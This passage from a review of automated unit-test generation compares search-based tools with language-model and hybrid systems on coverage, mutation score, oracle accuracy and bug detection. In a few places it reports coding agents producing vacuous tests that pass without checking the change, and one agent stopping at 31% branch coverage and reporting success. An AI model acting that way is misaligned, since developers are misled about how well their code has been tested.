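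The researchers started with GitBug Java, a collection of 199 bugs from 2023. EvoSuite supports Java only up to version 11, so they dropped 63 bugs from projects that need a newer version, leaving 136 bugs in 24 projects. For each bug, they selected one class that the repair had changed and gave every tool the faulty version, with a nominal limit of 120 seconds. They repeated each run ten times, then executed the tests on both the faulty and the repaired program. If the results differed, they counted the bug as reproduced.

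TestSpark's prompt contained the source code of the class and asked for tests that cover every line, but it included no worked examples. Three of the four models tested accept only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. One of these, GPT-4, failed in 1,229 of its 1,360 runs because the prompt did not fit. The fourth, GPT-4o, accepts 128,000 tokens and is the only model used in the comparison with the other tools.

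| | EvoSuite | Kex | TestSpark with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that compile | 97.30% | 99.99% | 57.97% |
| Mean line coverage | 46.44% | 38.60% | 38.13% |
| Mean branch coverage | 34.91% | 24.72% | 24.63% |
| Bugs reproduced | 5.88% | 7.35% | 0% |

The compilation figures support the argument from design, apart from a few failures that Abdullin and colleagues attribute to implementation problems in EvoSuite and Kex. TestSpark's low coverage is partly due to its poor compilation rate. In several classes where all its tests compiled, its coverage matched or exceeded that of EvoSuite and Kex.

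The paper's abstract states that the model-based tool, TestSpark, "significantly outperforms" the others in mutation score, but this depends on the choice of average. EvoSuite had the highest mean, at 30.56%, while TestSpark had the highest median, at only 6.32%. EvoSuite must therefore have scored below 6.32% on at least half of the classes and very well on some of the rest. TestSpark also won the most class-by-class comparisons of mutation score, with EvoSuite close behind. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o understood the intended behaviour better and wrote better oracles, and they found examples of this by manual inspection. Kex had the weakest mutation scores, partly because some of its oracles were wrong.

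The percentages imply that EvoSuite reproduced about eight bugs and Kex about ten. In statistical tests, Kex did better on eight bugs and EvoSuite on six, with two ties, so the two tools mostly reproduced different bugs. TestSpark reproduced none of the bugs in ten attempts at each.

However, the result shows only that EvoSuite and Kex sometimes reached the faulty behaviour, not that their tests would have alerted a developer to it. *Test Wars* would count the shop's bug as reproduced if EvoSuite generated a regression oracle for the 50-euro basket, even though that test would pass until somebody fixed the bug.

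The short time limit probably hurt the hand-built tools more than TestSpark. TestSpark could not adapt its work to the limit and took two to three minutes per class on average, while Kex needed more than its 120 seconds for some classes. However, leaving out newer Java projects helped EvoSuite, which could not have produced tests for the 63 bugs in them. The sample is also narrow, since 99 of the 136 bugs came from two projects, traccar and jsoup.

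The models' context limits date the study more than anything else. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and many of the classes were too long for the other three models. By contrast, Kammler and Sobania could send files of several thousand lines to their model in a single request.

### Bug detection with newer models

A comparison on real bugs in *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to the older tools. The paper presents AdverTest, which uses a language model in two roles. One writes tests, the other writes mutants that those tests miss, and they alternate for up to five rounds. The comparison also includes two simpler model-based tools. ChatUniTest gives the model the method and some context, and asks it to repair failing tests. HITS splits a long method into slices and requests tests for each.

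The researchers used 200 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java faults, and 47 from GrowingBugs, a newer collection. All three model-based tools ran on versions of DeepSeek V3.

| Tool | Bugs detected, Defects4J | Bugs detected, GrowingBugs |
|---|---|---|
| Randoop | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| EvoSuite | 44.4% | 40.4% |
| ChatUniTest | 13.5% | 31.9% |
| HITS | 61.4% | 61.7% |
| AdverTest | 66.6% | 66.0% |

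EvoSuite had the highest coverage on Defects4J, with 69% of lines and 62% of branches, but it detected far fewer bugs than HITS or AdverTest. This weakens the case for keeping it as the main generator. However, prompted models don't always do better than hand-built tools, since ChatUniTest detected fewer of the bugs than Randoop did. With a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, HITS detected only 33.9% of the bugs, fewer than EvoSuite, while AdverTest still detected 57.1%.

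Much of AdverTest's success comes from its repeated rounds. Using the weaker model on a sample of 50 bugs, it detected 54% of them, but only 26% when limited to its first set of tests. AdverTest, which beats EvoSuite, is therefore much more elaborate than a prompt with a few examples.

AdverTest may also have benefited from having more time. Chang and colleagues gave EvoSuite and Randoop 500 seconds, but they describe this limit as per bug in one place and per method in another. AdverTest took 485 seconds per method, and the 200 bugs involve 638 methods, so if the limit was per bug, AdverTest had about three times as long.

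These detection rates are not comparable to those in *Test Wars*. Chang and colleagues generated the tests on the repaired program and then ran them on the faulty one, so EvoSuite recorded correct values and its tests only had to detect deviations from them. Their experiment measures how well a suite would catch the bug if somebody reintroduced it. EvoSuite's method of reading values from execution should work best on that task, but the two stronger model-based tools still detected more bugs.

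### What survives now that agents run their own tests

A coding agent can compile a test, read the error and try again, so producing tests that compile is no longer a strong reason to choose a hand-built tool. An agent can also run the program to obtain an expected value. Even without an agent, a script can split the work between a model and an interpreter. In TestChain, a system described by Chu and colleagues, the model designs the inputs and a Python interpreter helps to calculate the outputs.

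EvoSuite always runs the program before it writes an assertion, while an agent may skip that step or use it badly. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) had agents write tests for code changes in real projects. Gemini CLI and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 did best, each succeeding on 77.5% of the tasks. But the benchmark classed 17% to 20% of each agent's results as redundant, which suggests that those tests passed without meaningfully checking the change.

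*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) looked for such empty tests by replacing the body of a function with a stub and counting the tests that still passed. The share of empty tests was lowest in Python, higher in C++ and highest in Rust. The agents' suites were much more comprehensive overall than those written by people, but the advantage shrank as projects grew. On large projects, the suites from OpenAI's Codex agent were about as good as the human ones.

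EvoSuite uses mutants to choose assertions, which guards against this weakness. A team can get the same protection for model-written tests by running a mutation tool on them, as Kammler and Sobania did. The remaining case for hand-built tools is therefore for the checking that EvoSuite does by default, which a team can do without EvoSuite's test generator.

Repeatability is still a partial argument for hand-built tools. A team can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but an agent that works over many steps has many more chances to take a different path on the next run. This matters when the team wants to generate the suite again and compare the results. It hardly matters once a suite exists, because the team can store the tests and run them without the model.

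### What a test suite costs

A hand-built tool needs only processor time, so its users don't pay a model provider. The price of model-written tests depends on the system around the model. In *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026), tests cost about 8 to 11 cents on average to generate with GPT-5 and usually less than 2 cents with smaller models. AdverTest cost 27 cents per method with DeepSeek V3.2, and HITS cost 41 cents. At AdverTest's price, tests for a library with 5,000 methods would cost $1,350, and the team would pay that again each time it regenerated them all.

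Repeated refinement accounts for much of the token use. In Kammler and Sobania's study, one plain request used an average of about 58,000 tokens per file, while the full system used 6.11 million, roughly 100 times as many. Token use and running time also vary by agent. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, for each mutant detected, Claude Code used 7.3 times as many input tokens as Codex and took 8.5 times as long.

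These sums are small beside a programmer's wages, so cost alone will seldom decide which method a team uses for a test suite it generates once and keeps. Cost matters more in continuous testing, where a tool tries thousands of new call sequences after every change, which Randoop can do for the price of the machine and its electricity.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of maintaining the older tools. *Test Wars* had to exclude almost a third of its bugs because EvoSuite supports Java only up to version 11, and Molinelli and colleagues found EvoSuite incompatible with five of the 15 Java projects they tried. Somebody has to update such a tool as the language changes, and until then its low running cost is of little use to a team with newer code.

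### Comments that state no rule

Many comments describe a method without stating anything a test could check. When a comment matches none of Jdoctor's patterns, Jdoctor produces nothing. A language model tends to produce output anyway, and successful compilation does not show that the comment supports that output.

Molinelli and colleagues measured this tendency in 2025. They took ten classes of varying length from each of 15 Java projects and wrote by hand every axiomatic oracle they could derive, which gave 389 oracles for 274 methods. Each oracle stated a condition on the input, a condition on a normal result, or a condition under which the method must throw an exception. Where a method had no basis for one of these kinds of oracle, the researchers recorded that a tool should produce nothing, which they did in 496 cases. At least two researchers reviewed each sample.

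They then ran Jdoctor, GPT-4o and their own tool Tratto, which uses grammar rules to restrict the output of a fine-tuned model. GPT-4o's prompt contained three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers checked all the answers by hand and counted an oracle as false if it was wrong, if there should have been none, or if it was true but incomplete. For a method that returns a positive integer, for example, `result != null` counted as false because it captures only part of the rule.

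| | Jdoctor | GPT-4o | Tratto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct oracles | 58 | 217 | 186 |
| False oracles | 35 | 701 | 72 |
| Correctly produced nothing (of 496) | 480 | 269 | 459 |
| Precision | 62% | 24% | 72% |
| Recall, as published | 16% | 89% | 52% |
| Share of all 389 oracles found | 15% | 56% | 48% |

The last two rows differ because the paper counts an oracle as missed only if the tool produced nothing for it. GPT-4o got 217 of the 389 oracles right and produced nothing for 26, so its published recall is 217/(217 + 26), or 89%. For the other 146, it apparently produced something wrong, and the calculation leaves these out. Measured against all 389 oracles, its recall is 217/389, or about 56%. The same correction lowers Tratto's recall by about five percentage points and Jdoctor's by less than one. GPT-4o still found the most oracles, but far fewer than its published recall suggests.

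GPT-4o's precision of 24% is also far below the 82% that Codex achieved in the 2022 study, even though GPT-4o is the newer model. This is mainly because MeMo had preselected the comments for Codex, whereas GPT-4o also had to work out whether there was an oracle to write. It wrote one in 227 of the 496 cases where it should have written none. It could give several false answers for the same case, which is how the total reached 701.

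Jdoctor and GPT-4o made different mistakes with a method called `printHeaders`. Its comment states that the method throws an exception if called on a closed result set. Jdoctor had no pattern for this rule, so it produced nothing. GPT-4o required the result set not to be null, which the comment does not state, and added "IOException may be thrown", which is English rather than Java code.

The 2022 study also discarded oracles that did not compile, whereas Molinelli and colleagues kept them. They report that 552 of GPT-4o's 1,213 results failed to compile, but the 1,213 include 295 cases in which it produced no oracle, so the failure rate among the 918 oracles it did produce was 60%. If all 552 were among the 701 false oracles, a compile check would have left 217 correct oracles and 149 false ones, raising precision from 24% to about 59%. GPT-4o and Tratto would then have the same F1 score,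 0.57, with recall measured against all 389 oracles.

Much of GPT-4o's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from the missing filter, which any coding agent could now apply. Even with the filter, GPT-4o would have 149 false oracles, about twice Tratto's 72 and four times Jdoctor's 35. A model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may be better at recognizing when a comment doesn't call for an oracle. But agents wrote redundant and vacuous tests in 2026, which suggests that checking that tests compile and pass does not solve the whole problem.

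Jdoctor's conservative approach caused it to miss 85% of the oracles, and 46 of the 58 it got right came from just two of the 15 projects. Its rules are sensitive to small changes in wording. It produced the right oracle from "the parameter passed to this method is null" but nothing from "if null is passed in". More than a third of the oracles it did produce were false.

Avoiding unwanted oracles matters more when a team runs a tool on a whole library, because most methods have no oracles. The main experiment included only methods with at least one. When Molinelli and colleagues added methods without oracles for Jdoctor and Tratto, bringing in 6,485 cases where a tool should produce nothing, Tratto's precision fell from 72% to 49%, while Jdoctor's fell only from 62% to 57%. They left GPT-4o out because checking its false oracles by hand would have taken too long. If it had produced unwanted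 oracles at the same rate as in the 496 original cases, it would have added almost 3,000 of them.

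## The case for combining the two

Search tools and language models tend to fail in different ways. For example, a search tool may never generate a valid date, while a model may call a method that does not exist. Simply running both and keeping all the tests helps a little. In the 2022 study, Codex and Randoop together covered 16% of the lines, two percentage points more than Codex alone. Supporters of hybrid systems expect a larger gain when each part works on the other's output.

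Four systems combine models with hand-built tools in different ways. CodaMosa and LLMSuite use a model to supply a search tool with starting tests. Tratto uses grammar rules to limit the oracles that a model can write, and MutGen uses a mutation tool to show a model which faults its tests miss.

| System | Inputs | Oracles | Check on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodaMosa | Pynguin's search, with starting tests from Codex | Pynguin's regression oracles | A parser, and the coverage each test adds |
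| LLMSuite | EvoSuite's search, with starting tests from GPT-4o | EvoSuite's regression oracles | A parser, and the coverage each test adds |
| Tratto | None (it needs an existing test suite) | A fine-tuned model that reads code and comments | Grammar and context rules |
| MutGen | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3, corrected to match the program's output | Test runs and mutants |

### Restarting a stalled search

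Lemieux, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *CODAMOSA*, added Codex to Pynguin. One of their examples is a Python function that raises a version number, for instance from 1.2.2 to 1.2.3. Pynguin called it with random strings, which the function rejected immediately. Changing a few characters of a random string almost never produces a valid version number, so coverage stopped improving. CodaMosa deals with such a stall in four steps:

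1. After 25 rounds without new coverage, it picks functions to target. The chance of picking a function is proportional to the share of it that no test has covered.
2. It sends Codex the module's source code, followed by the first line of a test for the chosen function, and Codex writes the rest.
3. A parser rewrites the answer as a series of simple assignments, the form that Pynguin's search can alter. It drops any statement it cannot convert, along with the statements that depend on it.
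4. The search mutates the new tests like any others. If they bring no improvement, CodaMosa waits twice as long before it turns to Codex again.

For the version function, Codex wrote a test with a valid version number but a wrong expected result. The error didn't matter because CodaMosa needed only the function call. The search then varied another argument, the position of the digit to increase, and reached the code that handles negative and out-of-range positions. Average coverage was 18.4% for the search alone, 64.5% for Codex alone and 91.8% for the combination.

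Few modules benefited that much. The researchers ran each method 16 times on each of 486 modules, for ten minutes per run. Nearly half of the modules came from a single project, Ansible. CodaMosa's coverage was significantly higher than the search's on 173 modules and lower on 10, with no clear difference on the other 303. Compared with Codex alone, CodaMosa's coverage was higher on 279 modules and lower on 4.

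Lemieux and colleagues also checked whether CodaMosa did better than pooling the tests from a search run and a Codex run, which together had twice as much time as CodaMosa. Of the 429 modules they could compare, CodaMosa was significantly better on 72 and worse on 43. The interaction between search and Codex therefore sometimes reaches code that neither reaches alone. On most modules, a team with spare computing time could do as well by running the two separately and pooling their tests.

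CodaMosa's prompt contained no worked examples, and when the researchers added one, coverage fell significantly on 49 modules and rose on 24. CodaMosa also spent an average of 413 of its 600 seconds waiting for Codex, so a faster model would leave much more time for the search.

*Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* presents LLMSuite, which applies the same idea to EvoSuite. After 20 generations without progress, LLMSuite prompts GPT-4o for tests of the whole class, has it rewrite them in the plain style EvoSuite can handle, and then prompts it five more times for cases the tests still miss. One class in the experiment processes phrasal verbs, and its main code runs only when it receives a word such as "gave_up" labeled as a verb. GPT-4o supplied such a test. EvoSuite could then combine it with one that labels the word as a noun, which the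 class handles differently.

The researchers gave each tool 15 minutes per class on 100 classes from five Java libraries. They also rebuilt CodaMosa for Java. These are the medians:

| | LLMSuite | CodaMosa for Java | EvoSuite | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 68.6% | 58.0% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mutation score | 63% | 52% | 58% | 38% |

LLMSuite gained 15 percentage points over EvoSuite in branch coverage but only five in mutation score. The researchers attribute this to EvoSuite still writing all the assertions, so any information GPT-4o had about the correct result is lost. The Java version of CodaMosa covered more branches than EvoSuite but had a lower mutation score, so better inputs do not guarantee stronger tests.

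The benefit also depends on the model. When Code Llama 13B replaced GPT-4o and each prompt covered one method, mean branch coverage on a subset of 60 classes was 48%, compared with 56% for EvoSuite alone. Code Llama was weaker than GPT-4o and also slow, which left less time for the search.

In another variant, GPT-4o supplied EvoSuite with only text strings, and coverage fell slightly. Special strings did matter in CodaMosa, in 15 of the 20 modules with the largest gains, but there Codex had supplied them inside complete tests, already in the right argument of the right call. A model apparently helps a search most by showing how to combine calls and arguments. It helped least with numerical code, such as a clustering algorithm, whose inputs carry little meaning for it to use.

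### Limiting what a model can write

Tratto produced far fewer false oracles than GPT-4o in the comparison by Molinelli and colleagues. It generates only the oracles, not the test inputs, and builds each oracle from units of Java code such as names, operators and numbers. For example, if a comment says that a constructor throws an exception when the parameter `loadFactor` is zero or negative, Tratto should derive the condition `loadFactor <= 0;`, which has four units.

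1. A fine-tuned version of Code Llama reads the method and its comment and decides whether there is an oracle to write at all.
2. A program lists everything that could appear in the oracle, including operators, common constants and the names of parameters, fields and methods.
3. A grammar and 27 further rules remove whatever would be illegal at this point. After `loadFactor`, which is a number, only comparison operators are left. After `loadFactor <=`, the list includes 0 and 1.
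4. The model chooses one unit from the list. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until it chooses the semicolon.

Tratto's rules ensure that the finished oracle compiles, so Tratto cannot produce a line of English in place of code, as GPT-4o did. But they don't ensure that the oracle is correct. `loadFactor <= 1;` is as valid under the rules as the right answer, and only how the model interprets the comment can prevent Tratto from generating it.

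To measure how much the rules contribute, the researchers trained a second version of Code Llama to write each oracle in one go. They tested both on 4,865 samples from Google's Guava library, held out of the training data. Tratto got 69% right and the simpler version 63%, so most of the accuracy comes from the fine-tuned model. The gap may overstate the value of the rules, because Tratto had also trained on about 163,000 examples of single choices that the simpler version was not trained on.

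Jdoctor's hand-written patterns made it too rigid to use widely, but they also helped produce training data for that model, its more flexible successor. The data began with 3,150 oracles from an automatically generated collection that Jdoctor's developers had published. Molinelli and colleagues corrected the collection by hand, added to it, and had ChatGPT rephrase the comments, which brought the total to 34,249 examples.

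Because Tratto supplies no test inputs, the researchers inserted its oracles into EvoSuite's tests for six projects. This raised the mutation score from 25% to 32% when the tests had only implicit oracles, and from 55% to 56% when they already had EvoSuite's regression oracles.

That second gain looks negligible, but the experiment could hardly have shown a large one. Mutants are altered versions of the present program, and regression oracles detect such alterations. An axiomatic oracle is most useful when the present program is wrong, but the script that inserted Tratto's oracles discarded every one that made a test fail. On the shop's code, it would have discarded the correct rule for the delivery fee as soon as a test with a 50-euro basket exposed the fault.

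### Showing a model what its tests miss

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, address the problem that model-written tests can run all of a program but check very little. For one method, such tests had 100% coverage but a mutation score of 4%. Their system, MutGen, adds the undetected mutants to the prompt. Chang and colleagues credit an earlier system, MuTAP, as the first to combine model-written tests with mutation testing, but MuTAP handled mutants one at a time.

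Take a method that checks whether a date is valid. One mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` and so rejects the first of April. The model tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, or a day well inside the month, which both accept. MutGen directs it to day 1 as follows:

1. It removes the comments from the code, because they sometimes mislead the model, and replaces them with a short summary that the model writes.
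2. PITest, a hand-built mutation tool, makes the mutants and reports which ones the tests fail to detect.
3. The prompt lists those mutants, each with its line number and the changed code, and asks for new tests.
4. MutGen runs the tests and returns the failing ones to the model with the error messages and a set of repair rules.
5. Tests that pass join the suite, and the process can start again with the mutants that remain.

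The mutation score for the date method was 70% after one round and 100% after two. The main experiment used Llama 3.3 on 104 short methods from HumanEval-Java, a standard set of programming exercises, and 100 solutions to harder problems from LeetCode. After one round, MutGen scored 89.5% on the first set and 89.1% on the second. A plain prompt to the same model scored 77.9% and 69.9%, and EvoSuite scored 69.5% and 58.9%. Setting EvoSuite to target mutants instead of coverage did not improve its results.

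These gaps are wider because the researchers dropped 56 of the 160 HumanEval-Java methods, those on which MutGen and EvoSuite both scored 100%. Putting them back would raise EvoSuite's average to about 80% and MutGen's to about 93%, shrinking the difference from 20 percentage points to 13. The exercises are also small and self-contained, so the model doesn't have to set up objects, and they are public, so it may have seen many of them in training.

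It is also unclear how much of MutGen's advantage comes from the mutants. When Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran four rounds, all three contributed, but replacing the comments with a summary contributed most. Part of the advantage therefore comes from better prompting, which doesn't depend on the mutation tool.

MutGen's weakest point is the source of its oracles. When a test fails because the expected and actual values differ, the repair rules require the model to replace the expected value with the actual one. On the shop's code, PITest would create the mutant that turns `>` into `>=`, which would lead the model to try a basket of exactly 50 euros. If the model applied the delivery rule correctly and set the expected fee to 0, the test would fail, and the repair would change the expected fee to 5. The test would then treat the bug as correct behaviour, even though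 it uses the one input that reveals it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original code is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that, in three projects with planted faults, a substantial fraction of model-written regression tests required the faulty behavior.

### Hybrids in industry

Meta has used such systems on its own products. Its TestGen-LLM accepts a model's test only if it builds, passes reliably and adds coverage, and most candidates fail at least one of these filters, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). A later system, ACH, requires the test to detect a new fault rather than add coverage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its use against privacy bugs.

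ACH starts from a past bug. It prompts the model, Llama 3.1, to write a similar bug into another class, and keeps the altered class if it builds and still passes the existing tests, which means those tests would not catch such a bug. A second prompt has the model judge whether the altered class behaves differently from the original, and a third has it write a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered class. Ordinary software then builds the test and runs it on both versions. An engineer who receives a test from ACH therefore knows that it builds, passes consistently and catches a bug that no existing test catches.

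This goes further than MutGen, because the model also writes the mutants. The only hand-built parts are simple filters and the machinery that compiles and runs code. One filter was important because the model often "introduced" a bug by adding a comment that described one, without changing the code. Removing added comments and discarding identical code, together with the second prompt, raised the recall for mutants that change nothing from 0.47 to 0.96.

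Foster and colleagues ran ACH on 10,795 Android classes. It produced 4,660 mutants that the model classified as real changes, and generated 571 tests from them. Nearly half of the tests (277) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM's filter would have rejected them. In trials in December 2024, engineers accepted 140 of the 191 tests they reviewed (73%). Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they considered only 36% possibly or definitely relevant, but they accepted many of the others for covering an awkward case or untested code.

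Acceptance differed widely between the two Meta teams. Engineers on Messenger accepted 90 of 100 tests, while engineers on WhatsApp accepted 50 of 91, although the WhatsApp group rated its tests as slightly more relevant. Foster and colleagues suspect a difference in team culture. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation* (2026) reports that users of another company tool, NL2Test, had adopted 2,730 of 3,196 generated tests (85.4%) by December 2025. That rate is hard to compare with Meta's overall 73% because acceptance depends on the reviewers as well as the tests, and neither rate measures how many bugs the tests found.

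*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that writes tests that are meant to fail. When an engineer proposes a risky change, a model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer intended, and lists ways an attempt to do that could go wrong. It turns each risk into a mutant of the old code and writes tests that distinguish the mutant from the old code. The system then runs these tests on the proposed change. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code points to a change in behaviour that may be a mistake.

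Most changes that the tests flag are deliberate, so rule-based checks and further prompts sort the test failures. This sorting cut human review by about 70%. In autumn 2025 the team asked 41 engineers whether a flagged change was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 cases took the engineers a few minutes each.

Only one in five alerts was a confirmed bug, which is a modest rate, but those bugs were real mistakes in code that was about to go live. The design also avoids part of the trouble with regression oracles. The old code supplies the expected result, and a person decides whether the difference matters soon after the change is made. If the shop's code had once been correct and somebody had replaced `>=` with `>`, a test with a 50-euro basket would have revealed the difference that day. The design would still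 miss a fault that was there from the start.

### Agents that call the tools themselves

A coding agent with command-line access can decide when to run a coverage tool, a mutation tool or a fuzzer (a program that feeds software large numbers of random or altered inputs). It then combines prompting with hand-built tools, without anyone having to design the combination. On this view, prompting has replaced the people who built systems around these tools more than it has replaced the tools themselves.

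The work needed to build the older hybrids supports this. To build CodaMosa, Lemieux and colleagues added about 3,700 lines of code to Pynguin and changed 700 more. Their parser could still convert only 59% of the statements that Codex wrote, and the lost statements would have mattered on two of the ten modules where CodaMosa did worse than the search alone. LLMSuite also needed its own parser for EvoSuite. An agent needs neither parser, because it can edit a test as ordinary code, run it and read the coverage report.

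Newer models have also weakened the case for adding a search tool. The experiments with CodaMosa, LLMSuite and MutGen used Codex, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old. With a newer model, Kammler and Sobania's system caught almost every mutant that Pynguin caught. A search can add little if the model's tests already reach nearly everything it would find. EvoSuite might still help on Java, but the LLMSuite paper leaves a comparison with agents to future work.

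To check whether its tests detect a fault, an agent still has to insert the fault and run the tests, using a compiler, a test runner and usually a mutation tool that people wrote. Those who raise the objection therefore accept the hybrid camp's main claim, that a model's output needs a check from outside the model. They dispute only whether people still have to connect the parts.

Hard-coded steps still matter for checking tests. MutGen's program requires it to run the mutation tool PITest, and ACH can only pass on tests that have caught a new fault. An agent may skip the mutation tool, or stop at 31% branch coverage and report success, as one did in *SCATE*. A team can let an agent choose how to write tests and still run the mutation tool itself before accepting them.

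## Whether generated checks follow the intention or the code

A mutation tool measures how well a team's tests detect changes to the current program, but not whether the program is correct. EvoSuite already generates oracles that detect such changes, taking their expected values from an actual run. If a language model's oracles also only describe current behaviour, the model offers better inputs and more readable tests, but no new way to find faults already in the program. To expose those, its oracles have to describe what the program was meant to do.

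Suppose the online shop lets customers save a copy of their basket for later:

```java
/** Returns an independent copy of this basket. */
Basket copy() {
    Basket c = new Basket();
    c.items = this.items;
    return c;
}
```

The method doesn't copy the list of items. Both baskets share one list, so anything the customer adds to the old basket also appears in the saved one. This test prefix reaches the fault:

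```java
Basket a = new Basket();
a.add(20);
Basket saved = a.copy();
a.add(30);
```

According to the comment, the saved basket should contain one item, so the oracle `assertEquals(1, saved.size())` fails and exposes the fault. But a model that traces the code correctly will get two items and write `assertEquals(2, saved.size())`, which passes. EvoSuite would write the same assertion after running the program. Being good at predicting what code does doesn't help here, because an accurate prediction makes the faulty result the test's expected value.

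*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) describes a real bug of this kind in jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. A constructor was supposed to make a deep copy of a list of permitted tags and attributes, but it reused some of the original's inner collections.

### Where an oracle gets its authority

The two assertions about the saved basket have the same form and run in the same way, but they differ in what a developer could cite to defend them. Mughal and Bilal call this the source of an oracle's authority. They distinguish seven sources and sort 83 peer-reviewed studies of model-based oracles by their main source.

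| Source of authority | Studies | Could it expose the fault in `copy()`? |
|---|---|---|
| A specification, including comments | 35 | Yes, because the comment calls for an independent copy |
| The present code or its existing tests | 17 | No |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Yes, if the model assumes that copies are independent |
| People | 7 | Yes, if they know what the shop wants |
| A separate reference program | 5 | Yes, unless it has the same fault |
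| An earlier version of the program | 2 | Only if somebody introduced the fault since then |
| Crashes and malformed output | 0 | No, because nothing crashes |

Existing tests are in the same row as the code because the systems under review use them as a record of what the code does, so any fault in the tests carries over to the oracles these systems generate. The last row is empty partly because Mughal and Bilal left out studies in which the model supplies only inputs and a crash is the only sign of failure.

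In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needs no specification. Such oracles work on undocumented code, but a developer who disputes a verdict has less to check it against. The model's own knowledge is the least reliable source, since it may be wrong with no visible sign, or may not fit a project that deliberately departs from convention. The value of a reference program depends on how independent it is, and several versions written by the same model are less independent than a program written by someone else.

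The classification involves judgement. When Mughal and Bilal coded the main source twice, the two passes agreed for 83% of the comparable studies from the database search and 86% of those they added later. Classification is also difficult in practice because many prompts contain both a comment and the code, and if the two conflict, only an experiment can show which one the model follows.

### What models do when the code is wrong

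Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, used 24 Java projects to test whether models follow the intended behaviour or the code. They showed models a method, a test prefix and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. In some cases they had planted a small fault in the method. A correct assertion describes the intended behaviour, so a model that follows the intention should accept it with or without the fault.

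These are the shares of correct assertions that each model accepted when the prompt also included the comment and the whole class:

| Model | Correct code | Faulty code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 16 |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% | 27 |

GPT-5-mini, which the researchers added in a later revision, judged assertions best when the code was correct, but its accuracy also fell the most when the code was wrong. The older general-purpose models had less room to fall because they already rejected around half of the correct assertions, sometimes for being too vague. Still, the pattern suggests that better reasoning about code does not solve the problem.

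For example, one model rejected a correct assertion, explaining that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. The researchers also tried asking GPT-4o-mini to summarise the method first, and warning it that the code might contain a bug, but neither changed the pattern.

Judging an assertion is a different task from writing one, though. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models write assertions only for correct code, so their results do not show how many bugs the models' own assertions would find.

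Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this directly. They had five models, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt Python exercises from three public benchmarks ten times each. They kept solutions that gave wrong answers without crashing, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the hardest to detect for each exercise. The models then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the wrong solution and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

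The models detected 25% of the faults when they wrote tests from the exercise description alone. When they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, they detected about 14%. In a new conversation with both the description and the code in the prompt, the detection rate was still 13.2 percentage points lower on average than with the description alone. Every model did worse, by between 9 and 18 points.

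Removing the description as well, leaving only the code, lowered detection by just another 1.9 points. The models hardly used the description once they had the code. A tool that puts a comment and the code into one prompt may therefore appear to base its oracles on the specification when they mostly follow the code.

The difference seems to come from the oracles rather than the test inputs. When the models had only the description, their tests often triggered fewer faults, meaning that they less often used an input on which the wrong and reference solutions differ. The tests still detected more faults, so their assertions must have been right more often on the inputs that did trigger one. Konstantinou and colleagues state this more cautiously because they did not check the assertions one by one.

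They also tried prompts that had the models summarise the code, reason step by step or verify their own tests. When these prompts included the faulty code, all three methods had average fault detection rates 13 to 16 points lower than the plain prompt with only the description.

Even the better figure leaves three-quarters of the faults undetected. The researchers had selected faults that were hard to find, and each model was testing its own faulty code, so a model that misread the exercise could repeat the error in its tests. The 25% therefore can't be used to estimate how many ordinary bugs a model would find. The comparison between the prompts is more informative, because the faults were the same for each.

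### Names, descriptions and requirements

If a method's body misleads a model, other parts of the project, such as names, may still convey what the method is for. In a further experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues took tests written by developers and replaced the test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, which is roughly how EvoSuite names things. With the comment and the whole class in the prompt, accuracy at judging assertions fell from 62.5% to 47.1% for GPT-4o-mini, from 49.9% to 39.7% for DeepSeek V3, and from 88.6% to 84.9% for Codestral. This is a problem for systems in which a search tool writes the prefix and a model adds the oracle, because the tool's names don't indicate what the code is meant to do.

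Good names may also explain the most encouraging result for models. Bodicoat and colleagues took 36 real Java bugs from a collection newer than the training data of their two models, StarCoder and GPT-4o-mini, which makes contamination unlikely. For each bug, they took a developer's test that exposes it, removed the assertions, and asked the models to write new ones given the rest of the test. Some prompts also contained the faulty method or the whole faulty class, but none mentioned a bug. An answer was successful if the completed test failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one.

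GPT-4o-mini did best when given the whole class and three worked examples, succeeding in 74% of runs, compared with 73% without the examples. Averaged over both models, examples raised the share of answers that compiled from 67% to 73% but lowered the success rate from 55% to 51%. As in the 2022 study of Codex, the examples seem to have helped more with the form of the answer than with its content.

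We can use the published averages to check whether the faulty code misled these models too.

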